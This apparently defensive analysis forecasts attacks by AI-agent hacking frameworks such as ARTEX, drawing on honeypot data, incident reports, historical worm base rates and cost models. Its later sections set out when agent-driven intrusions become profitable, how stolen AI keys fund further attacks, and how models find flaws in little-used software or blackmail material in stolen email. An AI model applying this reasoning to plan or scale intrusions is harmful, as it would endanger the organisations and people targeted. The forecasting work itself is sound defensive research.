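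Shadowserver's honeypots provide a rough check on how active the consoles are. Between 9 and 23 November, they recorded more than 10,000 events from more than 80 addresses that Shadowserver had identified as running one of the frameworks:

$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{events}}{80\ \text{sources} \times 15\ \text{days}} \approx 8\ \text{events per source per day}.$$

That is slow compared with the sources that attacked GreyNoise's decoys with PHP2Shell in October, which averaged more than 60 attempts a day. However, the two decoy networks differ, and an event isn't necessarily an attempt. The average of eight may also combine a few busy machines with many that appeared only once.

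Eighty sources are about 2% of the 4,200 instances. The other consoles may have been idle, or their owners may have been testing their own systems. Attackers who choose their targets also have no reason to visit a random decoy, and many attacks don't come from the console's own address.

McCarthy and Ramati describe a campaign they call ARTEX-Harvester, which they linked with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. Almost every request came through a different home or internet-provider address. The operator used more than 220 addresses against one target, nearly three times as many as Shadowserver's honeypots recorded from all the frameworks in two weeks. A victim who counted addresses would have reported many attackers, and Shadowserver, which matches addresses to consoles, would probably have missed the campaign.

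### Who used the frameworks, and against whom

Both criminals and state-linked groups use ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers* (2026), which summarizes the Microsoft report, lists targets of ARTEX campaigns, including financial institutions in South Korea and India, the British domain registrar 123 Reg, and the European Commission.

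The best-known attacks hit South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. One person may have carried out the attacks. CrowdStrike found personal details pointing to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026), but couldn't confirm the link (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). If the link is real, the case supports the FBI's view that ARTEX lets small groups run operations that used to need more people.

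Other criminals later adopted ARTEX. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a profit-seeking group, Storm-3358, that began using it against financial firms in October. *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) places the group in Cambodia and says it combined ARTEX with conventional tools. Jones also reports ARTEX attacks on dozens of Japanese companies, and Greig reports that financial institutions were among the Japanese victims.

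The attack on ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, shows how easily attempted compromises can be reported as successful ones when people repeat a number. Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group. The FBI's alert said the attack on ConnectWise's backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems, and Newsweek reported that version. But Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert from six days later, refers to attempted sign-ins, as does Bureau of AI's summary. Until somebody publishes the number of successful sign-ins, it is safer to count these customers as targets than as compromises.

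CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) allows a better comparison of targets and compromises. The China-linked group Vapor Panda used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports more than 200 targets. The group got deep into two Latin American foreign ministries, probably compromised a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East.

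Counting only those four ministries, the group got into about 2% of its targets. The real share may well be higher, because other break-ins could have gone unnoticed or unreported. That rate is about 12 times the Sality botnet's from mass scanning, but well below the 10–20% for GTG-1002 and the one in ten for the attacker who used PHP2Shell against firewalls. The gap with those two campaigns would be expected if ARTEX made it easy to add less promising targets, but with three campaigns and evidence of such different quality, it could just as easily be a coincidence. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press report that Bot Mutiny relies on cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

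CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but it gives no number. The FBI's December notice has no incident count either. It lists internet addresses tied to the attacks, and Constantin (2026) counts 102 of them in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI warns that cloud providers may since have given these addresses to someone else. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents.

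McCarthy and Ramati see "explosive growth" in successful attacks. They had connected nine incidents by the end of October, and companies disclosed another twenty in the next three weeks. Requests for help to Wiz's incident response team also tripled. Some of the growth is probably real, but disclosures can come weeks after a break-in, and more companies knew to look for ARTEX once it was in the news. The requests may partly reflect alarm over PHP2Shell, and Wiz sells protection against these attacks.

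### Stolen AI keys

Some attackers run language models at their victims' expense. On 13 November Amazon reported that several Chinese-linked groups were using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale. According to Greig, the groups used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) also describes attackers running their agents on stolen access. Amazon also found ARTEX in a separate campaign, in which attackers used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

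The key-stealing operation resembles a worm in that each stolen key can be used to find more. It can grow if each key pays for finding more than one new key before its owner cancels it, but nobody seems to have published how many new keys each one yields. As long as each key pays for finding at least one replacement, the operation can continue at almost no cost to the attackers, so the price of AI models may limit attack volume less than one would think.

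Attackers can steal AI credentials without using an agent. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoys that offered fake Amazon cloud credentials. Over six days, one operator working from six Google Cloud addresses used a single script to steal 53 of these credentials and try each one on Amazon's cheapest language model within ten seconds of taking it. Counting thefts of AI credentials as agent attacks will therefore overstate the number of agent attacks.

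### Familiar methods, more targets

CISA's main finding is that the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more ways into each one, while using the same methods against the same flaws as before. The FBI similarly described "familiar techniques at machine speed" in November. If this is right, past records are still useful for predicting how attackers get in, and are misleading mainly about how often they try.

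The known cases mostly involve familiar weaknesses. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for login secrets that developers had published by mistake. People have searched for such secrets by other means for years. The FBI's list of ways attackers get in consists largely of weak or stolen passwords, missing login checks and well-known types of programming error.

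But a new flaw can be a familiar type of error. Many of the errors on the FBI's list occur in software that organisations wrote for themselves, such as a portal for suppliers. These flaws usually have no CVE, because nobody else runs the software, and finding them used to require a person's attention. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at attacking neglected systems of this kind. So CISA's statement can be true of the types of flaw even if attackers are exploiting very different individual flaws than before, and the lists of exploited CVEs would not show the change.

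Published reports document the fastest attacks well, but not how long attacks typically take. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes another fast operation, in September. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* covers an intruder who sent 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. A language model can't process each request separately in that time, so ordinary code must have sent them in a batch. The whole intrusion lasted 16 days, which matters more to a defender than the speed of the batch.

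The claim about scale has weaker support, because CISA publishes no figures and there is no good baseline. The Bissa operator attacked millions of targets with a conventional script, so Vapor Panda's 200 seem like a lot only for an espionage group. Scale would be new if intruders could use agents to give thousands of targets the individual attention they used to reserve for a few, but the published cases reach only hundreds.

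The clearest evidence against CISA's finding would be agents regularly breaking in through previously unknown flaws in widely used products. A higher success rate against similar, well-defended targets would also count, since it would mean the agents were better at attacking and not just attacking more often. On the other side, investigators might find that a group had no more victims per month after adopting ARTEX than before. Microsoft describes groups using ARTEX to speed up their existing work, which suggests that such comparisons are possible, at least for the groups it has followed for years.

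Investigators are also more likely to recognise an agent that behaves in familiar ways. ARTEX is noisy and often puts words such as "artex" or "pentest" in the names it gives to programs and accounts. An agent that used an unusual method and left no such label could pass for a skilled person, and its work wouldn't appear in CISA's evidence. The finding is probably right about the attacks of autumn 2026, most of which came from one noisy program and its copies, but it is much weaker evidence about quieter agents that leave no such labels.

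## Which base rates the past waves give

ARTEX had been public for about four months when the FBI issued its December notice. That is too short a record to forecast from, so a forecast has to rely on older cases. The table compares ten cases. "Unknown" means the studies of that case give no usable figure.

| Case and what it hit | Public flaw or code to wide use | Early growth | What ended growth | Concentration of sources | Compromises per attempt | How long activity lasted |
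|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, Windows web servers | 23 days | doubled in 23–26 minutes | few victims left, built-in pause | low | unknown | over a year |
| Slammer, Microsoft databases | 6 months | doubled in 6–8.5 seconds | congestion, then few victims left | low | 1 in 57,000 | unknown |
| Witty, firewall software | 1 day | doubled in 3–4 minutes | few victims left | low | 1 in 360,000 | half gone in 12 hours |
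| Conficker, Windows computers | 4 weeks | unknown | unknown | low | unknown | over 5 years |
| Mirai, routers and cameras | 2 weeks after the code came out | 11,000 devices in 10 minutes, then doubled in 8 hours | few easy devices left | low | unknown | 10 years so far |
| Heartbleed, encrypted websites | 1 day | unknown | unknown | 7% of sources made 67% of attempts | 1 in 58 | unknown |
| Log4Shell, Java programs | 1 day | unknown | unknown | one address made 76% of attempts over five days | unknown | nearly 4 years at least |
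| React2Shell, websites | hours | sources doubled in 20 hours | unknown | 2 of 1,083 sources sent 56% | unknown | 7 months at least |
| PHP2Shell, web servers and firewalls | hours | new sources fell after day two | probably the lack of a reliable public exploit | 18% of sources sent over 80% | 1 in 105,000 on decoys | weeks at least |
| ARTEX, banks and governments | weeks | 160 new consoles a day | unknown | unknown | unknown | 4 months so far |

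The compromise rates were measured in different ways. Slammer and Witty attacked with single packets, so their rates are the share of all internet addresses that had a vulnerable machine when the worm started. Heartbleed's rate is the share of recorded attempts that got data out of a real server, 103 of 5,948. The rates range from one in 58 to one in 360,000, so there is no typical number of attempts per compromise.

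Growth rates are also hard to transfer to AI agents, because they depended on how each program probed. Even scanning, which has the longest record, has no single clear growth rate. *Have you SYN me?* puts the growth of scanning at 63% a year from 2015 to 2020, but its own yearly totals imply about 90%.

### Which patterns hold

Attackers mostly use weaknesses that are already public. Four of the ten cases are disclosed flaws by definition, so they can't test this. The support comes from the four worms, which all used flaws that had patches, and from Mirai, which used factory-set passwords. ARTEX is a partial exception, because it also finds flaws in software that organisations wrote for themselves.

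Attackers can exploit a known weakness soon after its disclosure. Witty's author needed a day, and attackers now start on a famous flaw within hours. A leak can have the same effect. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) traces WannaCry and NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine, to exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. The Shadow Brokers leaked these exploits in April 2017. WannaCry used them in May and NotPetya in June.

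A few sources send most of the traffic in all four cases of disclosed flaws, and in internet scanning generally. This pattern doesn't hold for worms and botnets, where every victim becomes a source. Where it does hold, it is useful mainly as a warning that one operator's decision to start or stop can change the total. *Have you SYN me?* finds that, apart from known scanning organisations, few sources come back to scan.

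Scanning activity as a whole lasts, but it fades unevenly. Scans with Mirai's fingerprint made up 46.5% of all scans in 2017 and 1% in 2022, then jumped to 39% in 2023 and fell to 5.3% in 2024. The researchers had no clear explanation for the jump. Surges of scanning after a disclosure usually fade within weeks, so a forecaster should expect a short peak followed by a long, uneven tail. Witty is the exception to the long tail because it destroyed the machines it ran on.

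In four cases, growth stopped because easy victims ran out. That is decent support for expecting the same of other waves, but all four were programs that spread by themselves. It may not apply to agents, which an operator can run from rented servers without infecting anything first. By contrast, PHP2Shell attacks stalled while millions of unpatched servers were still available, and the rapid growth in scanning ended in 2020 although the internet hadn't run out of addresses.

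ARTEX is the only case that tests whether code stays in use after its developer withdraws it. In one set of crawl data, nine-tenths of the ARTEX consoles appeared after the withdrawal. Mirai shows that published code can stay in use for ten years, which makes this pattern more believable, but it provides little evidence on whether removing the code quickly would have helped.

### A forecast model

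Attempts and compromises need separate calculations, because several operators can attack the same target and most attempts fail. The number of attempts in a period is

$$\text{attempts} = D \times T \times A,$$

where *D* is the number of active deployments (copies of the framework that people use to attack others), *T* is the average number of targets for each one, and *A* is the number of attempts per target. The number of compromises is

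$$\text{compromises} = R \times v \times s,$$

where *R* is the number of distinct targets reached, *v* is the share of them that are vulnerable, and *s* is the chance that an attack on a vulnerable target succeeds. If each operator picks targets at random from *N* exposed machines, then

$$R = N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{T}{N}\right)^{D}\right).$$

Suppose 100 operators each attack 1,000 machines, chosen at random from the 25,000 that run some product. They make 100,000 attacks but reach only about 24,600 different machines. Doubling the number of operators would double the attacks but reach fewer than 500 more machines. Real operators often work from the same lists, so their targets overlap even more.

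### Where the inputs come from

Unit 42 reconstructed one campaign from the operator's own files. The operator, based in Zhuhai, China, ran DeepSeek through an open-source agent program called Hermes Agent. In a May 2026 session, the agent used FOFA to list 84 servers running LangFlow, identified one as vulnerable and failed to exploit it. It then compared ten kinds of product and chose n8n, a program for automating office work, which had 25,209 exposed copies in China. It sampled about 100 of these and probed about 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent broke into none of them because the exploit needed a web form that worked without a login.

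The operator did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both methods. The true number is higher, because the operator had deleted one target list.

The low input for active deployments is 80, the number of addresses running a framework that hit Shadowserver's decoys in two weeks. The middle input is 800, close to the 815 distinct ARTEX deployments in Lake's count. The high input is 8,400, roughly the total number of ARTEX consoles seen in nearly six months. The middle input therefore assumes that about one console in ten ever attacks anyone, and nobody knows whether that is right.

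Targets per deployment vary much more. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations, Vapor Panda more than 200 and the PHP2Shell firewall attacker 240, so 300 is a reasonable middle estimate. But Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes an attacker who split a list of 170,000 web addresses into 17 files because scanning them all at once was too slow. If one deployment in ten had that many targets, which is a guess, the average would be about 17,000.

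Attempts per target range from one to around 100. Half of CrowdSec's PHP2Shell sources sent only one attempt, while one React2Shell attacker made about 100 in an hour. The middle value is ten, because the Heartbleed attackers who got data did so about nine times per machine.

The estimates for the share of targets that are vulnerable are 1% and 8%, from the agent's own results for LangFlow and n8n, and about 40%, from popular encrypted sites at the start of Heartbleed. The middle estimate for the chance of compromising a vulnerable target is 10%, because the firewall attacker took over 25 of 240 suitable machines and Sality compromised 8% of the machines that replied. The high estimate is 20%, the top of GTG-1002's range. The low estimate is 5%. If 1% of targets are vulnerable, this gives one success in 2,000 targets, which matches the Bissa operation's result.

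### Six months of a new framework

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active deployments | 80 | 800 | 8,400 |
| Targets per deployment | 30 | 300 | 17,000 |
| Attempts per target | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total attempts | 2,400 | 2.4 million | 14 billion |
| Distinct targets reached | 2,400 | 240,000 | 41 million |
| Share vulnerable | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Total compromises | 1 | 1,900 | 3 million |

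The low and middle columns don't account for overlap between operators. In the high column, operators pick from 42 million machines, about the number of PHP services that Censys counted in October.

The outer columns are too extreme to use as a forecast, because they need every input to be at its limit at once. If the inputs vary independently, a fairer upper limit comes from

$$\log_{10}\frac{\text{upper}}{\text{middle}} = \sqrt{\sum_i\left(\log_{10}\frac{\text{high}_i}{\text{middle}_i}\right)^2},$$

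and the lower limit works the same way. This gives 44,000 to 440 million attempts and roughly 40 to 280,000 compromises. These are about 90% ranges if each input's range is one too, which is optimistic for inputs taken from so few campaigns.

The number of attempts varies most with targets per deployment. Raising that input from its low to its high value, with the other two at their middle values, multiplies attempts by nearly 570, compared with about 100 for either of the others.

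The number of targets per operator seems to drive compromises as well, but the simple formula exaggerates its effect. Operators who attack more targets choose them less carefully and succeed less often. Accounting for the tenth of operators with long lists raises the middle forecast from 1,900 compromises to about 8,500 if they succeed only once in 2,000 targets, as Bissa did, and to about 109,000 if they succeed at the usual rate. With the lower success rate, the upper limit drops to around 50,000, and the number of active deployments becomes the largest source of uncertainty about compromises. A good estimate of how many consoles are used to attack anyone would therefore improve the forecast more than another honeypot count of attempts. Attempts per target affect the compromise formula only as far as extra tries raise the chance of success.

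Wiz's count of incidents provides one rough check on the forecast. By late November it had reached 29, about 1/65 of the middle forecast, but public counts miss many incidents. The public count for React2Shell was 30 to 50 organisations before the Bissa server revealed 900. If Wiz's count is equally incomplete, the true number is between 500 and 900, which is below the middle forecast but well inside the range.

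### Uncertainty with so few waves

A simple Bayesian estimate shows how little a handful of cases can prove. Suppose every possible probability of some outcome, from 0 to 100%, seems equally likely at first. After the outcome has happened in *k* of *n* cases, the estimate for the next case is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

| Outcome | Record so far | Estimate for the next case | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
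| An agent breaks into a vulnerable n8n server | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1–53% |
| Withdrawn attack code keeps spreading | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22–97% |
| A self-spreading program runs short of victims | 4 of 4 | 83% | 55–99% |

The last row leaves out Conficker, whose ending is unknown. Four out of four could occur even if the pattern failed nearly half the time. The zero in the first row doesn't show that agents can't break into such servers. The formula assumes no prior knowledge, so someone with good reasons to expect an outcome could justify a higher estimate, but they should state those reasons separately from the count.

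The same approach works for events per year. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, and treat it and WannaCry as plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever. With a standard prior that adds half an event to the count, one worm on that scale in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025 gives a rate of about 5% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.6% to 14%. The top of that interval is 22 times the bottom. If AI tripled the true rate, the new rate could easily still fall inside the old interval, so we couldn't detect the change from the historical record alone for many years.

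Cases also have to be independent to count separately, and many aren't. WannaCry and NotPetya, for example, relied on the same leak. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents involving AI agents but only three actors, so three is the safer sample size for questions about how attackers behave. In one of the seven, an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, agents mapped 21 connected systems and took over more than 85 accounts in about four days. Forecasters have to define a compromise in advance, because this attack could count as one, 21 or more than 85.

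### The bias toward famous cases

The worked forecast is for a framework as popular as ARTEX, and most frameworks are less popular. On 22 November, Shadowserver counted about 2,600 instances of ARTEX and an average of around 80 for each of the other 14 frameworks it tracks. For a framework with 80 instances, the middle forecast scales down to 25 active deployments and about 60 compromises in six months, instead of 1,900 compromises. Even those 14 aren't a random sample, because a framework had to attract some attention before Shadowserver started looking for it.

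The first question about a new framework is whether it will become popular. One success among 15 is a better starting point for that estimate than ARTEX's own history, and by the formula above it gives about a 12% chance. Heartbleed, Log4Shell and React2Shell are likewise a poor starting point for software flaws, because they are three of the most heavily attacked in a decade, whereas attackers ignore about 95% of flaws. PHP2Shell is more informative than its small number of victims suggests, because it became famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

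Much of the evidence on how many targets one operator attacks also has a selection bias, because it comes from three operators who carelessly exposed their files. The Bissa operator and UAT-10147 left theirs in open directories. The operator in Unit 42's report exposed everything when the agent, told to start a file server, started it in the operator's home directory. More careful operators might attack fewer targets, or just as many without being discovered.

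Victim counts vary widely between operators, even among those who got caught. SC Media's *AI-generated React2Shell malware infects 90 hosts* describes a campaign that exploited the same flaw as Bissa but had about a tenth as many victims. The Bissa figures are imprecise, since The DFIR Report says in one place that the system scanned "millions" of targets and in another only that it appeared capable of doing so.

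The remedy is to choose the reference class before looking at outcomes. A researcher could take every framework that Shadowserver tracked in November 2026, or every flaw in widely used web software above a set severity, and follow all of them for six months. That would produce many uneventful cases, which the present record lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes the further difficulty that incident reports rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend.

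### How published forecasts compare

FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecasts how many CVEs will appear each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median forecast of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, a fourfold range. CVEs are easier to forecast than attacks because the CVE catalogue is public and has decades of complete data, so a forecast of agent attacks with a narrower range deserves suspicion.

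The forecast's accuracy depends on which version is scored. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gave the February forecast as 43,757, found publications running 46% above it, and raised the total to 65,632. The new total is 50% above 43,757 but only 10% above Infosecurity Magazine's median, and it is well inside the interval. The two starting figures probably come from different models. According to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*, FIRST designed its new model to capture the range of outcomes as well as make the best single guess.

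The year before, 49,972 CVEs appeared, at the upper limit of FIRST's range. According to Computer Weekly, Éireann Leverett of FIRST called the prediction "bang on", which is generous for a result at the edge of the range. However, FIRST changed its method and now allows more room for unexpectedly high totals. Its median forecasts for 2027 and 2028, 51,018 and 53,289, already look low compared with the revised total for 2026.

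Gamblin attributes nearly all of the 2026 error to two organisations that greatly increased their activity. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) gives AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting as the broader causes. Under either explanation, extrapolating the past trend missed a change in the behaviour of a few large contributors. A similar change would also make a forecast of scanning or attack attempts wrong.

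The closest published model to the one above comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. They first estimate these numbers for attackers without AI, then estimate how each would change if an AI model reached a given score on two tests of hacking ability. They run thousands of random combinations of these estimates to get a range of total damage.

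Nine experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing experts supplied the other estimates. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, but the worked forecast has the same weakness, since the two inputs with the widest ranges are both quantities. The estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

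The main advantage of these models over a simple base rate is that they can change as AI does, but they rely on opinion to link test scores to real attacks. Historical data wouldn't easily replace that opinion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that victims often keep breaches private, attackers don't publish their attempts, and both sides adapt, so models built on past data soon go out of date. Repetition can also make weak numbers seem more authoritative. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes a related kind of model, repeats Anthropic's undefined 80–90% figure for GTG-1002 as a sign of a turning point.

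Surveys ask experts for forecasts directly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and another six years at that pace would bring them to about $87 billion, so the median expert expects growth to slow even in the rapid scenario. Growth could slow, as it did for scanning after 2020, but the forecast is odd if rapid AI progress is supposed to make cybercrime worse. The losses also come largely from fraud, so they are a poor measure of break-ins.

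Halstead and Righetti asked about 20 people per survey round what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop, within three months, an exploit powerful enough for a major worm. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. These conditional estimates may stay useful longer than the forecasts of when AI would reach that level. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2029, but after Anthropic developed its Mythos model in 2026, Halstead and Righetti thought both dates looked too late.

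Some expert studies don't produce rates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts on which AI risks matter most. One of them claimed that attacks involving AI already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year. Nobody has measured AI's share of attack losses, so the claim shows how worried the expert was but can't serve as a base rate.

Forecasting tournaments at least produce predictions that can be scored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered disruption to critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026 and drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. But one yes-or-no result can't show whether a forecaster who said 5% was better calibrated than one who said 15%. Comparing their calibration takes dozens of similar questions,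 and the initiative has since closed.

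## Where the past records fail for AI agents

The forecast model multiplies operators by targets as if each operator could attack any number of machines. That was nearly true for worms and scanners, because a dollar of server time buys about 36 billion probes. An AI agent has to run a language model on every target, and that computing costs money. This cost alone would make agents attack fewer machines than scripts do. But agents can also look for a different weakness in each victim and change an attack that fails, and their models keep improving, so forecasts based on the old records could be too high or too low.

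### What a target costs an attacker

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why the cost per victim matters in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. In a scalable attack, such as a worm or a mass phishing email, reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. In a non-scalable attack each victim takes separate effort, so the cost doubles too. If *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people, Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the two cases as

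$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N) \ \ \text{(scalable)}, \qquad C(N) \propto N \ \ \text{(non-scalable)}.$$

Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* describes a talk in which Herley said that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible". An attacker whose method doesn't scale has to choose whom to attack.

Agent attacks are non-scalable by this definition, because the computing bill grows with every target. But they need very little human effort per target, and human effort was the main expense of non-scalable attacks when Herley wrote.

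Suppose an operator sends agents against *n* targets. Each target costs *c*, a share *p* of them yields a break-in, and each break-in is worth *V* after the expense of turning it into money. Then

$$\text{profit} = n\,(pV - c), \qquad \text{which is positive only if } pV > c, \ \text{or } V > \frac{c}{p}.$$

The number of targets doesn't affect the condition. An attack that loses money on the average target loses more as the operator adds targets. The main point of *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, is that the average has to include failures. A thief can occasionally get into a bank account with the name of the owner's dog, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they open are worth.

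A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives a rough value for *c*. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in 5 hours 18 minutes on its quickest run, using an estimated $50 of computing. The average run presumably cost more, though many real targets are easier. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $50 run would cost about $3.85 a year later.

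The table shows how much the average break-in must be worth at each price, using success rates from earlier cases.

| Success rate per target | At $50 a target | At $3.85 a target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (PHP2Shell firewall attacker) | $500 | $38 |
| 1 in 50 (Vapor Panda, known break-ins only) | $2,500 | $190 |
| 1 in 600 (Sality) | $30,000 | $2,300 |
| 1 in 2,000 (Bissa) | $100,000 | $7,700 |

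A break-in at a mid-sized company is very likely worth more than $500 to an extortionist. Few break-ins are worth $100,000, so at today's price an operator who sent agents against every target would probably lose money. A year of falling prices would make many more targets worth attacking, but not all of them.

The 13-fold figure may not apply to hacking, because it comes from tests of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, on tests that include software engineering, which would cut the $50 cost to $5–10 in a year. But Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new, initially 75-fold a year. If that rate lasted a full year, the $50 cost would fall below $1.

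These prices make the high end of the forecast look implausible for agents working alone. An operator who sent an agent against 17,000 targets would pay $850,000 at $50 each, or $65,000 at the following year's prices. The forecast's middle input of 300 targets would cost $15,000 at $50 each, which a small gang could afford. For now, attackers use scripts for long target lists, with AI in a supporting role, as in the Bissa operation.

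Some attackers can ignore the break-even condition. A spy agency isn't trying to make a profit. When someone uses a stolen access key, the key's owner pays the bill, and Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. When agents attack without a human attacker, as in Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, no one is comparing profit with cost.

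### Choosing targets cheaply

Finding victims worth attacking adds to the cost of an attack, and Herley considered this a serious obstacle. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Herley was writing about ordinary internet users, who show few such signs. Servers are much easier to sort, because many show which product and version they run.

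The PHP2Shell attacker cut a list of 19,000 firewalls to 240 and took control of 25 of them. At $50 a target, sending AI agents against the 240 would have cost $12,000, or $480 per break-in. Sending them against all 19,000 would have cost $950,000, or $38,000 per break-in if none of the others had been breached. The real attacker had a ready-made exploit, which must have been far cheaper to run than agents. A cheap search that narrows the list before an expensive attack can therefore lower the cost per break-in more than a year of falling AI prices.

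### Small victims

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, add a cost that the attacker pays only once:

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{victims}) - \text{cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit}.$$

When a person has to find the flaw, only software with many users is worth the effort of attacking. A program with 10,000 users takes less work to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers mostly leave it alone. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make programs with few users worth attacking.

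The researchers tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, including three that were severe. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per severe flaw.

Carlini and colleagues thought that this was still too expensive. They cite an average reward of $501 for flaws of the same general type, but in the products of companies with millions of users. A flaw that affects a few hundred people is worth much less, and the $90 leaves out the work of checking 54 reports. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the $90 would have dropped to about $2 after eighteen months. If they fell fivefold a year, it would have dropped to about $8. The conclusion could easily be out of date, although nobody seems to have repeated the test.

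Models could also increase how much attackers can earn from each victim. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of every victim because reading each one's files would take too long. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, cheap models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard search tool, with fewer false alarms. Running the models cost $60–100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. A stronger model found from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model on everyone's emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

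There is a little evidence that criminals have started doing this. Sophos strongly suspects that an attacker using DragonForce ransomware had AI write a report on the victim's stolen data, including the legal risks, to pressure the victim during negotiations.

Herley would reply that gaining access doesn't guarantee making money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords depended on people willing to pass the money on, and there were never enough of them. Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptocurrency has since made it easier to collect payments. But many compromised machines are still worth very little. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers, or at most 18 cents each. That price is old, but an agent that costs dollars per target would be a wasteful way to build a botnet of home computers. Attackers will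 probably keep using scripts for that for at least a few years.

### Will agents run out of victims?

Four of the earlier waves stopped growing because they ran short of easy victims. A worm usually had only one way in, but an agent can try a stolen login at one organisation, a forgotten test server at the next and a supplier's access at a third.

Suppose there are *m* kinds of weakness, and each affects a share *v* of organisations independently of the others. The share with at least one is

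$$1-(1-v)^m.$$

If each of 50 weaknesses independently affects 1% of organisations, a worm that uses one of them can reach 1%, while an agent that can find all 50 can get into 39%. If every organisation fixed one of the 50, the agent's share would barely change.

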